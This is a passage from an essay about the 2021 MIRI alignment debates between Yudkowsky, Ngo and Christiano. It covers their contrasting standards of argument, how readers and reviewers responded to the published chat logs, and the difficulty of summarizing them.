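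When Vaniver asked in March 2022 why Yudkowsky sounded so unlike the others, Christiano attributed it to moderate differences in how they think and large differences in how they communicate. He thought the differences in communication came partly from different skills and tastes, and partly from different ideas about the standards discussion should meet. He was not trying to explain the whole disagreement. He also said he had joined the debate because he thought Yudkowsky was overselling his own way of thinking about the future.

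If Christiano and Yudkowsky hold discussion to different standards, they may judge the same exchange differently. Christiano wanted probabilities he could score, so he was disappointed when a discussion produced no bet. Yudkowsky was often trying to get someone to see a structure, and even winning a bet on next year's benchmarks would not have done that.

In his June 2022 list of agreements and disagreements, Christiano criticized Yudkowsky's way of arguing more bluntly. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations and argued for them fairly clearly, but made confident assertions that went well beyond what those arguments could support. He also thought Yudkowsky brought little new evidence and mostly reasoned from first principles or drew controversial conclusions from undisputed facts. He believed that resolving the disagreements would take a different approach. Ngo had said something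 similar about expected utility in September 2021, so the two moderates who debated Yudkowsky longest had much the same criticism.

### Informing readers

MIRI published the logs on its blog and three forums, and later as audio, to give people a "relatively unfiltered snapshot" of debates about alignment. As soon as Ngo and Yudkowsky finished on 4 October, Ngo proposed that they start turning the debate into a public document, and Soares told him that Bensinger was already working on it. Ngo evidently thought the conversations could be useful to others, even though he doubted how much he had learned from the latest one.

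In *Practically a Book Review*, his review of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander called the dialogues "pretty good". He valued them as a "rare window" into what AI safety researchers think, because discussions between prominent people in the field are rarely public. He also said he was trying to "trudge through them".

Other people also found the logs hard to get through. Shah, who summarized them for his newsletter, wrote in an email reproduced in Shah and Yudkowsky that conversation is "a lot harder to accurately summarize than blog posts or papers". Yudkowsky was so particular about the wording of summaries partly because he expected many people to learn about the debate only through them.

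One reader of the 14 September log said they might be interested but would need a short summary first. Somebody wrote one of about 500 words and called it "comically oversimplified". The reader said it helped a little but was still too long. The next summary was a single sentence, to the effect that the two men disagreed about how hard alignment is and were discussing possible reasons why. It was accurate but gave no indication of who might be right.

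It is hard to know how the logs affected the people who did read them. The Metaculus forecast and the informal survey after the takeoff debate shifted slightly towards Yudkowsky. Most of the other evidence comes from comments, and people who comment on nearly 200,000 words of chat are unusually interested in the subject.

Some readers did learn something. One reader of the first log thanked Ngo for an argument they had never heard before. Ngo had argued that human genes can pass on very little of what parents know, so each person has to learn it again, which makes humans better at unfamiliar tasks. The same reader granted Yudkowsky's point that ignorance makes people overestimate how separate two abilities are, and said they were "updating a little". But like Ngo, they could not see how Yudkowsky had arrived at the picture of intelligence behind that point.

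Another reader tried to work out what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism. They distinguished systems that reliably bring about some outcome, as judged by an observer, from systems that model possible outcomes and choose between them. Yudkowsky told the reader to set aside the second kind for now and think only about powerful "outcome pumps", because one should understand work before the engines that do it. The reader wasn't convinced, and suggested that people in physics may have reached the general idea of work by thinking about particular engines first. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had put the point this clearly in their debates, and someone confused by the logs could learn more from this exchange than from another hour of debate.

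Others were annoyed. One quoted Ngo's claim that human goals come from emotions and reward signals, and that minds without these would be much safer. The reader complained that Yudkowsky answered with a remark about pivotal acts when he could simply have agreed or pointed out a flaw. Even the commenter who shared Yudkowsky's sense of deep theories found it "extremely frustrating" to hear repeatedly about a concept that nobody could make clear, and praised Ngo for his patience.

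Thinking about readers could also get in the way of the debate. On 14 September Ngo asked Yudkowsky how governments would respond to AI. Ngo already had a rough idea of the answer but thought some readers of the transcript would not. Yudkowsky protested that he could hardly be expected to know, and felt that Ngo was attributing a weak position to him. The discussion that followed led to their quarrel over Covid-19.

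Yudkowsky had described a similar problem that morning. He said his basic failure in his 2008 debate with Hanson had been to let the audience influence him. They were nodding along to Hanson, so he concentrated on how Hanson might be right and how to persuade them. He said he should also have asked how reality might differ from his beliefs in the other direction, which might have led him to consider that AI could advance even faster than he was arguing.

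People have continued to use the logs. An audio edition, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, came out in September 2025 with a reminder that the conversations date from 2021. Its episode with Shah lasts two hours and 46 minutes.

The strongest testimony about the dialogues' effect on a reader comes from the LessWrong reviewer who regretted helping to build up the alignment field. The reviewer thought that engaging with the dialogues more closely, or seeing more discussion of them, would have prevented the mistake. But the reviewer also found the arguments "kind of closed off", because the pessimists spent the conversations explaining why one proposal after another would fail. The reviewer most wanted to see Yudkowsky talk next with Soares or Wentworth about what to do if the pessimists are right.
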